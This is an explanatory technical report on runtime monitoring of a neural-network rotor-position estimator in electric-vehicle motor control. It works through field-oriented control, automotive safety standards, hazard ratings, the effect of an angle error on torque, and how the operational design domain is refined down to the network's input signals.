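# Runtime Monitoring of AI-Based Motor Control in Cars: From the Operational Design Domain to Component-Level Monitors

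## Electric motor control with a neural network

An electric car's motor turns battery power into torque, and an electronic controller adjusts that torque thousands of times a second. The controller needs to know the angle of the motor's rotating part, called the rotor position. Traditionally, a sensor on the shaft measures this angle. Some newer controllers replace the sensor with a small neural network that estimates the angle from the motor's currents and voltages. A wrong angle leads to the wrong torque, and nobody can fully predict how a trained network will respond to inputs unlike those in its training data. Engineers therefore add runtime monitoring, which runs checks alongside the network while the car drives and switches to a simpler method when the estimate looks unreliable.

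The running example is one such controller, which Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) worked through in their white paper, *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*. Two of the four authors work for Infineon, a German chip maker, and two for the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (Fraunhofer IKS) near Munich.

### How the motor produces torque

Many electric cars use a permanent-magnet synchronous motor, whose rotor carries magnets. The stator, the fixed part around the rotor, has three windings spaced 120° apart. Current in the windings creates a magnetic field whose direction depends on the balance between the three currents. The rotor's magnets tend to line up with this field, as a compass needle does.

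The magnets turn to line up with the field, so the current produces no torque when the field already points along them. In the simplest version of this motor, a field at right angles to the magnets gives the most torque per ampere. The magnets move with the rotor, so the controller has to keep rotating the field to maintain that angle, and to do this it needs the rotor position at every instant.

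A figure in degrees can refer to either the shaft angle or the electrical angle. A motor with several pairs of magnetic poles goes through several magnetic cycles in one turn of the shaft. The control equations use the electrical angle, which equals the shaft angle multiplied by the number of pole pairs. With four pole pairs, 3° of electrical angle is only 0.75° at the shaft. Scholz and colleagues do not say which angle they mean by "position", but the electrical angle is the natural reading because the controller uses it.

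### Field-oriented control

The standard method is field-oriented control, which describes the motor's currents in a frame that turns with the rotor. The three stator currents rise and fall with every magnetic cycle, but in this frame they become two nearly constant values, which simple controllers can hold at their targets.

In the running example, the loop begins when the vehicle control unit, the computer that interprets the driver's pedal input, sends a torque or speed command to the motor-control unit. If the command is a speed, an outer controller converts it into a torque command. The torque command then becomes a pair of target currents.

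Next the controller measures the phase currents $i_a$, $i_b$ and $i_c$ and reduces them to two with the Clarke transform:

$$i_\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(i_a - \tfrac{1}{2}i_b - \tfrac{1}{2}i_c\right), \qquad i_\beta = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(i_b - i_c\right)$$

The step loses no information if the three currents add up to zero, as they do in a motor with no neutral wire. The pair $(i_\alpha, i_\beta)$ is a vector in a plane fixed to the stator, and this vector rotates as the motor runs.

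The Park transform then turns this arrow into the rotor's frame. Here the rotor position $\theta$ enters for the first time:

$$i_d = i_\alpha\cos\theta + i_\beta\sin\theta, \qquad i_q = -i_\alpha\sin\theta + i_\beta\cos\theta$$

The component $i_d$ lies along the magnets and $i_q$ at right angles to them. For a motor with magnets on the surface of the rotor, the torque is

$$T = \tfrac{3}{2}\,p\,\psi\,i_q$$

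where $p$ is the number of pole pairs and $\psi$ measures the strength of the magnets. Motors with buried magnets, common in cars, have a second term that depends on both currents.

Two current controllers compare $i_d$ and $i_q$ with their targets and compute the voltages $v_d$ and $v_q$ that should remove the difference. The inverse Park transform uses $\theta$ a second time, to turn these voltages back into the stator's frame:

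$$v_\alpha = v_d\cos\theta - v_q\sin\theta, \qquad v_\beta = v_d\sin\theta + v_q\cos\theta$$

Finally, the inverter, a set of fast electronic switches between the battery and the motor, connects and disconnects the battery in rapid pulses that average out to those voltages.

As an invented example of the first half of the loop, suppose that $\theta$ is 30° and the phase currents are −5, 10 and −5 amperes. The Clarke transform gives $i_\alpha = -5$ and $i_\beta = 8.66$. The Park transform then gives $i_d = 0$ and $i_q = 10$, so all of the current produces torque. If the value of $\theta$ were wrong, the same measurements would give different values of $i_d$ and $i_q$, and the controllers would drive these wrong values to their targets. The loop's current readings would then look correct, but the real torque would be off by an amount that depends on the size of the angle error.

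*Machine Learning for the Control and Monitoring of Electric Machine Drives* (Zhang, Wallscheid and Porrmann, 2021) puts typical update rates for motor control in the range of ten kilohertz, or one pass of the control loop every 100 microseconds. At that rate, a motor shaft spinning at 6000 revolutions per minute (rpm) turns 3.6° between passes, so an estimate that arrives one pass late is noticeably wrong unless the software corrects for the delay.

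### The AI position sensor

Zhang and colleagues point out that a learned model could replace almost any block of this loop, or the whole loop. The running example replaces only the source of $\theta$. The transforms, the current controllers and the inverter control stay conventional. The network takes the currents $i_\alpha$ and $i_\beta$ and the voltages $v_\alpha$ and $v_\beta$ as inputs, and returns estimates $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{c}$ of the sine and cosine of the rotor position.

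There is a practical reason for two outputs where one angle would seem enough. The angle jumps from 360° to 0° once per cycle, and a network trained on the raw angle would have to reproduce that jump. Sine and cosine pass through the same point smoothly. The two-argument arctangent recovers the angle:

$$\hat{\theta} = \operatorname{atan2}(\hat{s}, \hat{c})$$

The two-argument arctangent uses the signs of both the sine and cosine estimates to pick the right quadrant, which an ordinary arctangent of their ratio cannot do. The Park transform needs only the sine and cosine, so the arctangent matters mainly for computing the speed and for stating errors in degrees. The network's outputs may not satisfy the identity $\hat{s}^2+\hat{c}^2=1$, as a true sine and cosine would, and the arctangent discards any discrepancy.

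The white paper is inconsistent about where the voltages come from. Its use case description applies the Clarke transform to three phase voltages, which suggests measured values. Its robustness analysis instead uses the outputs of the inverse Park transform, which are the voltages that the controller commands. The second version needs no voltage sensors, but it has two consequences for monitoring the network. First, the inverter never delivers exactly the commanded voltage. Second, the controller uses $\theta$ to compute the command, so an error in the network's last estimate affects its next inputs.

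Scholz and colleagues do not report the layers or size of their network. *Accelerate AI Based Software Development on Infineon AURIX TC4x Microcontroller*, a worked example from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB and Simulink, gives an idea of the scale. Its network has the same inputs and outputs and is designed for the same family of Infineon chips. It is a multi-layer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. One suggested configuration has six hidden layers of 36 units and takes the current sample and nine past samples of each signal. That makes 40 input values and roughly 8,200 adjustable weights (own count from these figures), which is tiny by present standards. The past samples matter because the position shows up partly in how quickly the currents change, which a single sample cannot show.

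Training the network requires the sensor that it is meant to replace. In the MathWorks example, an encoder on the shaft of a small motor measures the true angle while the software logs voltages and currents. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the measured angles. After training, the network runs alongside the encoder and the software compares their angles, but the motor is still controlled using the encoder's angle.

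MathWorks' second example, *Neural Network Based Position Estimation for Field-Oriented Control of PMSM*, lets the user switch the control loop over to the network's estimate. This is the harder test of the two, because the network's errors then affect the motor and return through the network's inputs. The network also receives its own previous sine and cosine outputs as inputs, which gives errors another way to persist. MathWorks states that the motor's speed "approximately matches" its target on real hardware, but gives no position error in degrees.

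### Why the method is weak near standstill

Scholz and colleagues use their network only "for higher speeds". The reason lies in the physics of the motor, and a better network would not remove it. For the simplest permanent-magnet motor the voltages and currents obey

$$v_\alpha = R\,i_\alpha + L\frac{di_\alpha}{dt} - \omega\psi\sin\theta, \qquad v_\beta = R\,i_\beta + L\frac{di_\beta}{dt} + \omega\psi\cos\theta$$

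where $R$ is the resistance of a winding, $L$ its inductance and $\omega$ the electrical speed. The last term in each equation is the back-EMF, the voltage that the moving magnets induce in the windings. It is the only term that contains $\theta$, and it is proportional to speed. At standstill it vanishes, and the four inputs then hold no trace of the rotor position.

At low speed the back-EMF still carries a trace of the rotor's angle, but small errors obscure it. As another invented example, suppose a motor has a back-EMF of 20 volts at full speed and an error of 0.2 volts, perhaps because the winding has warmed up and its resistance has risen. If the error acts at right angles to the back-EMF, it shifts the apparent angle by about 0.6° at full speed. At 5% of full speed the back-EMF is only 1 volt, and the same error shifts the angle by about 11°. Zhang and colleagues describe the same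 weakness in induction motors, which have no magnets. They write that voltage bias and uncertain resistance degrade estimates from the voltage equations at low frequency, and that these estimates become much more reliable at high speed.

In motors whose inductance varies with the rotor's angle, the controller can determine the rotor's position even at rest by injecting a rapid test voltage and measuring the response. Scholz and colleagues do not describe using this method. They also do not state the speed at which their network takes over or what supplies the angle below that speed, although something must supply it for a car to start from rest.

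The second MathWorks example includes low speeds, but sparsely. By default, it simulates 1,000 combinations of speed and torque between 10% and 100% of rated speed, but only 100 points below 10%, at nearly constant torque. It also records each point only after the currents and voltages have settled, so the training data leave out acceleration and braking.

### What leaving out the sensor gains

A position sensor costs money, takes up space at the end of the shaft and needs wiring. Scholz and colleagues cite cost, complexity and space as reasons for dropping it, but don't quantify the saving. Gecic and Garcia (2025) make the same case for virtual sensors in general in *Verification and Deployment of AI-Based Virtual Sensors on Infineon AURIX TC4x*, a joint demonstration by Infineon and MathWorks. In its second example, MathWorks also claims "increased accuracy", which is harder to accept for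 a network trained with encoder readings as the ground truth.

Most of the saving disappears if the design keeps a sensor for starting and slow driving. Sensorless control also long predates this use of neural networks. Conventional estimators solve the motor equations directly and remove the need for the same sensor. The advantage of a network is that it can learn effects that are hard to model, such as magnetic saturation, provided that the training data contain them. The white paper does not compare its network with a conventional estimator, so it is unclear which performs better.

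Omitting the shaft encoder also affects safety, because an encoder makes a wrong estimate easy to detect by subtracting the estimate from the measured value. The car then has no direct measurement for comparison, so any monitor has to judge the estimate indirectly.

### Operating conditions and levels of monitoring

Monitoring starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which a system or function is designed to operate safely. For a whole car, these might include road types and weather. Scholz and colleagues specify limits on torque and speed for the motor-control unit and refine them step by step, down to the noise in the current and voltage signals that reach the network.

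An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs that differ from the data on which the network was trained. Hard acceleration, for example, lies within the ODD of any car, but it could well be out of distribution for a network trained only on settled currents. An OOD alarm does not prove that the estimate is wrong, because the network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly. The network may also fail on a familiar input.

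Scholz and colleagues argue that no single layer of monitoring can guarantee safety, and they spread the checks over three levels. These levels are named component, system and vehicle in the chapter on monitoring, but component, sub-system and system in the conclusion. "System" therefore means the motor-control unit in the chapter and the whole vehicle in the conclusion. The rest of this report uses the names in the left-hand column below.

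| Level | What it contains | Name in the monitoring chapter | Name in the conclusion | Typical checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The neural network with its inputs and outputs | Component | Component | OOD detection, plausibility of sensor signals, confidence in the prediction |
| Sub-system | The motor-control unit: network, conventional controller and inverter control | System | Sub-system | Comparison of the network's output with expected behaviour, backup controller |
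| System | The vehicle, including the functions that decide its operating mode | Vehicle | System | Operation within the ODD, change to a safe mode |

### Three safety standards

Scholz and colleagues build on three documents published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Each covers a different way the position estimate could go wrong.

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, such as a broken current sensor or a programming error. It explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a fault-free system does its job. It also defines the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigour. The 2018 edition is still in use in October 2026. A draft revision of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as verification, is due to begin a twelve-week ballot on 14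 October 2026, according to ISO.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards caused by shortcomings in a function's specification or performance rather than by something breaking. One example is a network that estimates the angle incorrectly in an unusually hot motor. However, the standard addresses functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings, especially driver assistance and automated driving. A motor controller does not need this awareness, so the standard fits it imperfectly, and Scholz and colleagues in effect borrow its concepts, including the ODD. The current edition dates from 2022, and ISO began work on a revision in July 2026.

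ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), comes closest to covering a neural network that controls a motor. It addresses insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in road vehicles, with a focus on machine learning, but gives no detailed guidance on particular methods such as deep neural networks. As a publicly available specification (PAS), it has less formal standing than a full international standard. A full standard may follow, but *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, the first part of a planned ISO 8800 series, was still only a proposal in March 2026. That month ISO also dropped a proposal for a second part of the existing specification. Developers therefore have to work with the December 2024 text.

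### Origin and limits of the Infineon and Fraunhofer IKS case

Scholz and colleagues evaluated the network on only one test motor, with a speed of 6000 rpm, and do not give its make or type. They acknowledge that it does not represent full automotive-scale systems, but expect the method to carry over after retraining and fresh validation. That is plausible for the procedure but much less so for the numbers, because the simulations behind their error limit used loads between 0.0025 and 0.004 newton-metres, whereas the drive motor of a passenger car typically delivers a few hundred.

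The authors also have ties to the hardware. Infineon published the white paper, makes the AURIX microcontrollers on which the demonstration runs, and recommends them in the text as a suitable platform. Power Systems Design reported in *Microcontrollers for Embedded AI Application Development Receive Safety Assessment from Fraunhofer IKS* that the institute had assessed the same chip family under its own evaluation framework. The MathWorks examples offer only limited outside support because they promote software for the same chips and nothing shows that they use the white paper's motor or networks.

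Still, the white paper reports that a constant offset in the inputs may degrade the position estimate, and that none of the four OOD detectors tested catches every kind of disturbance. Companies have little reason to invent such unfavorable results, so they are easier to believe than the paper's general assurances about safety and efficiency.

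## From vehicle hazards to a limit on rotor-position error

Before engineers build a monitor, they decide which errors it must catch. Under ISO 26262, they start with the vehicle and list the ways a malfunctioning motor could hurt someone. They rate each hazard and write a safety goal, a top-level requirement to prevent it. They then derive limits on individual signals, including the rotor position, from these goals.

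### Hazards of a traction motor

A traction motor, which drives the wheels, can endanger people in four main ways. It can accelerate the car without a command, brake it without a command, stop driving it, or push it in the wrong direction. The Dutch chip maker NXP notes in *High-Voltage (HV) Inverter Safety System Concept for ISO 26262 Compliance* (2020) that most battery-electric cars have no clutch. Without one, neither the driver nor the electronics can stop a malfunctioning motor by disconnecting it from the wheels.

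The ASIL of a hazard depends on three estimates: how badly people could be injured (severity, S1 to S3), how often the car is in the relevant situation (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). Only S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D. Each step down in any estimate lowers the rating by one level, until ordinary quality management is enough.

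Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, applied this scheme to electric cars for the US road safety regulator, using 69 operational situations. If the motor accelerates uncontrollably in heavy traffic at 100 to 130 km/h, the crash can be fatal (S3), the situation is common (E4), and the driver of a rear-wheel-drive car can hardly control the car (C3), so the rating is D. For front-wheel drive they put controllability at C2, which would lower the rating to C. If the car loses propulsion above 130 km/h on a slippery road in poor visibility, severity and controllability again get the worst ratings, but such driving makes up only about 1% of operating time (E2), so the rating is B. They then give each hazard its highest rating from any situation, which for loss of propulsion is D.

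Two other chip makers have published example ratings. Infineon's *32-bit TriCore™ AURIX™ TC3xx microcontroller* is an introductory guide to functional safety for traction inverters. *Towards Functional Safety in Traction Inverter* (Liu, You and Lotzenburger, 2026) presents a worked design from Texas Instruments.

| Hazard | Becker and colleagues | NXP | Infineon | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
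| Unintended acceleration | D | D (while stopped) | D (any unintended torque) | C or D |
| Unintended braking | Not rated separately | Not listed | D (any unintended torque) | C |
| Loss of drive | D | B | Not listed | A |
| Torque in the wrong direction | C | D | D (any unintended torque) | Not listed |
| Fault-tolerant time interval | Left open | 200 ms | 60 ms or less | 750 ms, to be set by the user |

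The sources agree that unintended acceleration deserves a rating at or near the top, but their ratings for loss of drive range from A to D. The ratings differ partly because of who made them. The carmaker normally performs this analysis, and NXP acknowledges that a chip supplier has difficulty getting the results and has to assume a reasonable set of worst cases. The ratings also depend on judgement. Becker and colleagues report that their analysts disagreed about some hazards, and that no public statistics exist on how well drivers control such situations. For functions that operate only at zero speed, Becker and colleagues rate unintended acceleration from standstill at only B because collisions happen at lower speed, whereas NXP rates its standstill hazard D. A developer therefore cannot copy a rating from a published concept without checking it against the car in question.

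### How much time a monitor has

Engineers also assign each safety goal a fault-tolerant time interval, the time from a fault to the possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A monitor has to detect the fault and the inverter has to reach a safe state within that interval, so detection can use only part of it. Becker and colleagues recommend basing the interval on established industry data. Where none exist, they want the system to reach the safe state as fast as its technology allows.

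The published values differ by more than a factor of twelve. If a stationary car suddenly accelerated at 3 m/s² (an invented figure), it would move about half a centimetre in 60 ms, 6 cm in 200 ms and 84 cm in 750 ms. By then it would be travelling at 8 km/h and could hit someone crossing just in front of it.

A controller that runs 10,000 times a second completes 600 passes of the control loop in even 60 ms. One bad position estimate will hardly move a car, so a monitor can wait for several suspicious samples before it raises an alarm. Infineon separately treats faults that can destroy components, such as excessive phase current. These faults leave only a few microseconds to react and usually require dedicated hardware.

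### From the safety goal to the rotor position

Liu and colleagues analyse unintended acceleration with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the faults, or combinations of faults, that can produce it. A wrong position signal can cause the hazard on its own, because it leads to the wrong switching pattern in the inverter, and so to the wrong currents and the wrong torque. Liu and colleagues therefore assign ASIL D to the requirement that the inverter measure the rotor position correctly.

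Liu and colleagues' design has two position-sensing circuits. ISO 26262 lets developers split an ASIL D requirement between independent elements, which allows Liu and colleagues to develop the sensing circuits to ASIL B. The microcontroller compares the two readings and triggers a safe state if both are valid but disagree. This comparison is developed to ASIL D. A car without a shaft sensor cannot make this comparison, so its developers have to meet the ASIL D requirement in another way.

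The AI position sensor also changes the fault tree. Liu and colleagues treat a faulty current sensor and a faulty position sensor as separate causes. These causes are linked when a network computes the position from the currents, because a faulty current sensor then distorts both the measured current and the angle that the controller uses to interpret it.

### How an angle error changes the torque

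The motor equations show how large an angle error has to be before it matters. Take a motor with magnets on the surface of its rotor, and suppose that the controller aims for no current along the magnets and a current $I$ at right angles to them. The estimated electrical angle is wrong by $\delta$, so that $\hat{\theta} = \theta + \delta$. The current controllers still reach their targets, but in a frame that is turned by $\delta$ from the real rotor. In the rotor's true frame the currents are

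$$i_d = -I\sin\delta, \qquad i_q = I\cos\delta$$

Only $i_q$ produces torque in this motor, so the actual torque $T$ relates to the commanded torque $T^*$ as

$$T = \tfrac{3}{2}\,p\,\psi\,I\cos\delta = T^*\cos\delta$$

The following values are own calculations from these formulas:

| Electrical angle error | Torque as a share of the command | Torque lost | Current along the magnets as a share of $I$ |
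|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 99.86% | 0.14% | 5% |
| 10° | 98.5% | 1.5% | 17% |
| 30° | 87% | 13% | 50% |
| 60° | 50% | 50% | 87% |
| 90° | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 120° | −50% | Torque reversed | 87% |

Small errors reduce torque only slightly because the cosine is nearly flat around zero. The cosine never exceeds 1, so in this idealised case an angle error cannot make the motor deliver more torque than commanded. As the error grows, the car gradually loses drive. Beyond 90° the torque reverses, so a command to drive forward brakes the car and a command for regenerative braking accelerates it.

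The controller's current readings do not show the rotor-position error, so the error can also mislead torque monitors that rely on those readings. *Research on Motor Safety Monitoring Control for Powertrain Control System* (Jing, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts motor torque from the current signal. If the prediction uses the faulty angle, it will return the commanded torque instead of the real one.

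### When small errors matter more

The cosine rule assumes that the controller wants no current along the magnets. At high speed, where Scholz and colleagues use their network, this assumption often fails. The back-EMF approaches the battery voltage, and many controllers respond with a negative $i_d$ that partly cancels the magnets' field, a technique known as field weakening. With targets $i_d^*$ and $i_q^*$, the real torque-producing current becomes

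$$i_q = i_q^*\cos\delta + i_d^*\sin\delta$$

For small errors, the second term is proportional to the error, and its sign depends on the error's direction. If the field-weakening current is as large as the torque-producing current, an error of +3° reduces the torque by 5.4%, and an error of −3° increases it by 5.1% (own calculation, assuming that the controllers still reach their targets).

A position error is more worrying when no torque is commanded. If the driver lifts off the pedal and only the field-weakening current flows, the first term is zero but the second is not. With a 3° error, the motor drives or brakes the car with about 5% of the torque that the same current could produce at right angles to the magnets, and with a 30° error, it does so with 50%. An error below 90° can therefore cause unintended acceleration.

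Motors with buried magnets need a separate calculation because their torque depends on both currents even without field weakening. Hu and Cao (2021) identify sensor errors and variations between motors as leading causes of inaccurate torque in mass-produced drives of this type, and report that performance is worse at high speed.

If the error changes during each turn, the torque also pulsates. *Effects of Rotor Position Error in the Performance of Field-Oriented-Controlled PMSM Drives* (2016) derives a model of this torque ripple and reports good agreement with tests on an 80 kW surface-magnet motor. The tests ran from 100 newton-metres at 1000 rpm to 55 newton-metres at 9000 rpm, so experiments support the link between angle error and torque in motors of the size used in cars.

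The formulas use the electrical angle. Infineon gives three or four pole pairs as normal for traction motors, so an error of 3° at the shaft becomes 9° or 12° electrical. Under the cosine rule, this reduces the torque by 1.2% or 2.2%, compared with 0.14% for an error of 3° electrical. With four pole pairs, the torque reverses once the shaft error exceeds 22.5°.

### Where the ±3° tolerance comes from

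Scholz and colleagues set a target tolerance of ±3° for their network's position error. They do not state whether this is a shaft angle or an electrical angle, so the torque error this tolerance allows is also uncertain.

To find the tolerance, Scholz and colleagues simulated the motor-control unit and added a constant offset (bias) and random scatter (Gaussian noise) to the position signal. They then checked how far the motor's speed deviated from its intended value, with limits of 2% on the deviation and 10 ms on how long it lasted. At loads between 0.0025 and 0.004 newton-metres, biases from −10° to −5° and noise with a variance below 0.001 met a 99.5% acceptability threshold. From this they proposed a conservative limit of ±3°, which leaves a margin for errors in the closed control loop.

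The bias range is puzzling because it excludes zero. Read literally, it means that a position signal 5° off would pass while a perfect one might not, and that the whole ±3° band lies outside the range that was acceptable in the simulations. The white paper does not explain this. The range may describe how the lower limit moved with load, from −10° in the easiest case to −5° in the hardest. If so, ±3° would leave a margin of at least 2° on the negative side, but the positive limit would be unknown. Alternatively, a plus sign may be missing before the 5, or the simulated motor may have had its own offset, which a negative bias cancelled.

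The other figures are also hard to interpret. The variance has no unit. If it is in radians squared, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8°, but if it is in degrees squared, the standard deviation is only 0.03°. It is also unclear whether the 99.5% refers to individual time steps or whole simulation runs.

A more basic limitation is that the derivation starts from the speed of a small motor, not from a vehicle hazard. A car is heavy, so its speed responds slowly to a torque error. At 100 km/h, an unintended acceleration of 2 m/s² takes 0.28 seconds to change the speed by 2% (own calculation). That is longer than the fault-tolerant time interval in the NXP and Infineon concepts. A limit on speed deviation that works on a test bench could therefore let a dangerous torque error pass in a car.

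Deriving the limit from the vehicle would start with the largest torque error that the safety goal allows. Published goals do not specify this number. Becker and colleagues write "TBD" for both the acceleration and its duration. If a carmaker allowed a 10% torque error, the angle error could reach almost 26° under the cosine rule. With a field-weakening current as large as the torque-producing current, the limit would fall to about 5.5° (own calculation). By this measure, ±3° electrical looks reasonable, but ±3° at the shaft would be too loose for a motor with three or four pole pairs. It could also be too loose for other reasons. Infineon asks for an angle response within ±0.2° at 10,000 rpm, although it also does not specify whether the angle is electrical or mechanical.

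The tolerance also does not specify how long an error may last. An error of 20° for one pass of the control loop may do no harm, while a smaller error that lasts 60 ms may violate the safety goal. A monitor that checks only the ±3° limit would treat the brief 20° error as a failure because it does not account for duration.

### How a hazard can arise without a broken part

Scholz and colleagues trace hazards from AI components back to the development process. A weak process leaves the network without a property that safety depends on, such as robustness. The network then produces a wrong output, which leads to a hazard. In their example, a gap in the training data makes the network less robust and later causes errors.

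For the motor, the chain might begin when developers train the network only on data from well-calibrated current sensors, so it does not learn to cope with a constant offset. Years later, a sensor in one car drifts, the network returns the wrong angle, and the motor delivers the wrong torque.

A hardware fault usually has a more definite origin than a weakness in the network. A broken wire in a position sensor, for example, appears at a particular moment in a particular car. Liu and colleagues list such failures, including short circuits and a lost excitation signal, and pair each with a safety mechanism, often a check that the signal lies within its valid range. A weakness in the network is present in every car that runs the same version, but stays hidden until certain inputs expose it. The network's output may still be a normal-looking sine and cosine, which would pass a range check. Simply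 adding a second copy of the network does not help, because it would make the same mistake when given the same inputs.

Scholz and colleagues write that these insufficiencies "often lack a clear deterministic cause". The error can still be repeatable, since an ordinary trained network gives the same output for the same inputs. But engineers cannot identify one defective part or line of code to repair.

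A hardware fault can also produce a plausible but wrong angle. *Influence of Machine Parameter Variation on Quantified PSOE in Feedforward Controlled PMSM* (2024) describes how a fault can shift the calibrated alignment between a conventional position sensor and the rotor, leading to unexpected torque. In the motor example, hardware and AI causes combine, because the current sensor drifts and the network responds poorly to the drift.

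The middle link of the chain, the network's lack of robustness, explains little by itself because it largely restates that modest disturbances cause large errors. It is still useful because developers can measure robustness before release by deliberately disturbing the inputs. They can also look for the origin of a weakness in the concept phase, where Scholz and colleagues identify an incomplete ODD as one source of hazards. If the ODD omits hard acceleration or a hot motor, developers have no reason to collect training data for that condition.

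## Refining the operational design domain from the vehicle to the network's inputs

The AI position sensor has no direct inputs for most conditions in a car's ODD, such as the weather. A hot day affects it only by changing how its two voltage inputs relate to its two current inputs. Engineers therefore translate the vehicle's conditions into limits for the motor-control unit, and those limits into properties of the four signals. Scholz and colleagues call this hierarchical ODD refinement.

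*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) separates three ideas that engineers often mix up. The operational domain covers everything about the surroundings in which vehicles move. The ODD is the part of that domain for which engineers have designed a particular system. The ODD specification is the written list of statements, such as "speed of at most 60 km/h", that describes the ODD. An ODD can contain infinitely many conditions, but the list is finite and can omit a condition that matters.

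*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes a related distinction in ISO 34503, a standard for specifying the ODDs of automated driving systems. The standard separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions a system may meet in the real world. Designers have to bring the ODD as close to the target operational domain as they can and make sure that the system switches off outside the ODD. The switch-off requirement is hard to apply to a motor controller, because a driver can take over when lane keeping switches off but cannot estimate the rotor position. If the network cannot handle a condition, another estimator has to take over or the car has to avoid the condition, for example by reducing torque before the motor gets too hot.

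### The procedure by development phase

*Unified AI-Product Lifecycle Based on Road-Vehicle Safety Standards* (Zafar, Kelly and Mata, 2025) combines ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 in one development process. The process follows the V-model of ISO 26262, in which development runs down from the vehicle to individual components and testing runs back up through the same levels. The white paper, which Zafar and Mata co-wrote, summarises this process.

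The table combines that summary with requirements from ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins (2025) sets out these requirements for BSI, the British standards body, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*.

| Phase | What enters | What engineers decide | What they write down | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Intended function, expected vehicle conditions | Safety goals and coarse ODD boundaries | Hazard analysis, first ODD, acceptance criteria | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 |
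| System design | Safety goals, coarse ODD | Which requirements and limits apply to the network and which to conventional parts | Safety concepts, refined ODD, safety requirements for the AI system | ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 |
| AI component design | Safety requirements, refined ODD | Allowed inputs, training data, type of network | Input space definition, dataset requirements, known weaknesses | ISO/PAS 8800 |
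| Verification and validation | Trained network, requirements, separate test data | Whether the network meets its requirements throughout the allowed inputs | Test reports, input regions where the network fails | ISO/PAS 8800, with ISO 26262 for conventional parts |
| Operation | Field data, alarms, planned updates | Whether earlier assumptions still hold | Results of the reassessment | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 |

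In the concept phase, engineers might write only that the car drives at up to 160 km/h in any European climate. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gives an example from outside the car industry of how to draw up a first list of operating conditions. Domain experts supply operational scenarios that should cover their full range. The engineers derive the system's ODD from these scenarios, then refine it for the learned model and its associated processing.

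Whether a motor controller needs ISO 21448 is debatable. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) consider ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for a network that estimates the remaining charge in a car's battery, because the function uses no complex sensors such as cameras or radar. The same reasoning applies to the AI position sensor. Even without ISO 21448, developers would still have to refine the operational design domain, because ISO/PAS 8800 also requires them to define the network's allowed inputs.

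The system's design determines which standard applies to each part. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its trained model, while ISO 26262 covers everything else, including conventional processing inside the AI system. The Clarke transform would therefore fall under ISO 26262 even if the developers package it with the network. Skoglund and colleagues add that designers can make the AI requirements easier to meet by restricting the operating conditions or by adding a different algorithm or sensor.

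During AI component design, developers express the conditions as signals. ISO/PAS 8800 covers this step in clause 9.5.3, "Refinement of the input space definition for AI safety lifecycle". According to ISO's published table of contents, the clause takes up less than one of the document's 172 pages, so it probably does not give a detailed method. Hawkins says developers have to refine the definition enough to start the AI safety lifecycle, which leaves the level of detail largely to them.

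Hawkins divides the input space into a semantic input space, which describes the conditions in which the vehicle has to operate safely, and a syntactic input space, which describes the data, including format and resolution. In the motor example, winding temperature and torque belong to the semantic part, and the sampling rate and noise of the four signals belong to the syntactic part. Developers need both, because a current reading can have the right format and a normal value even when the motor is hotter than it ever was in the training data.

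The definition then determines which data to collect. In an example from Hawkins, the developers of a detector for British road signs start with about 52,000 images from German roads. They remove signs that do not apply in the UK and add synthetic images because the collection has too few images of heavy rain. Developers of a motor controller would face a similar problem with recordings from a different motor or from a test bench that never gets hot.

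For verification, Hawkins has people outside the development team create the test data, with extra images at the extremes of each range. Tests with artificial haze show that the detector reaches its required score only up to a haze level of 0.5. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report such a limit to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system, who can then restrict the ODD or add a safety measure. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that the standard also recommends using weaknesses found in operation when deriving AI safety requirements. After release, a new model or a change in system configuration triggers a reassessment.

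### A worked refinement

The following table shows a refined ODD for an invented car. Its wheels have a radius of 0.32 m, and its motor is connected to them by a fixed gear and turns ten times for each turn of the wheels. The motor has four pole pairs, a magnet strength $\psi$ of 0.07 volt-seconds and a winding resistance of 10 milliohms at 20 °C. The control loop runs 10,000 times a second. A dagger marks the kinds of limit that Scholz and colleagues name in their refinement. The other entries and all the numbers are illustrative.

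| Vehicle condition | Limit for the motor-control unit | Limit for the network's inputs | What a monitor can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 160 km/h | Motor speed up to 13,300 rpm† | Electrical frequency up to 880 Hz, unexpected delay up to 9 µs | Average speed of the driven wheels times the gear ratio, time stamps of the samples |
| Starting and driving below 12 km/h | Another estimator supplies the angle below 1000 rpm | Electrical frequency of at least 67 Hz | Average speed of the driven wheels times the gear ratio |
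| Full acceleration and regenerative braking | Torque between −210 and 210 newton-metres† | Current vector up to 500 A long | Length of the current vector |
| Air temperature from −30 to 45 °C, including long climbs | Winding temperature from −30 to 150 °C | Voltages and currents that match a resistance of 8 to 15 milliohms | Temperature sensor in the winding |
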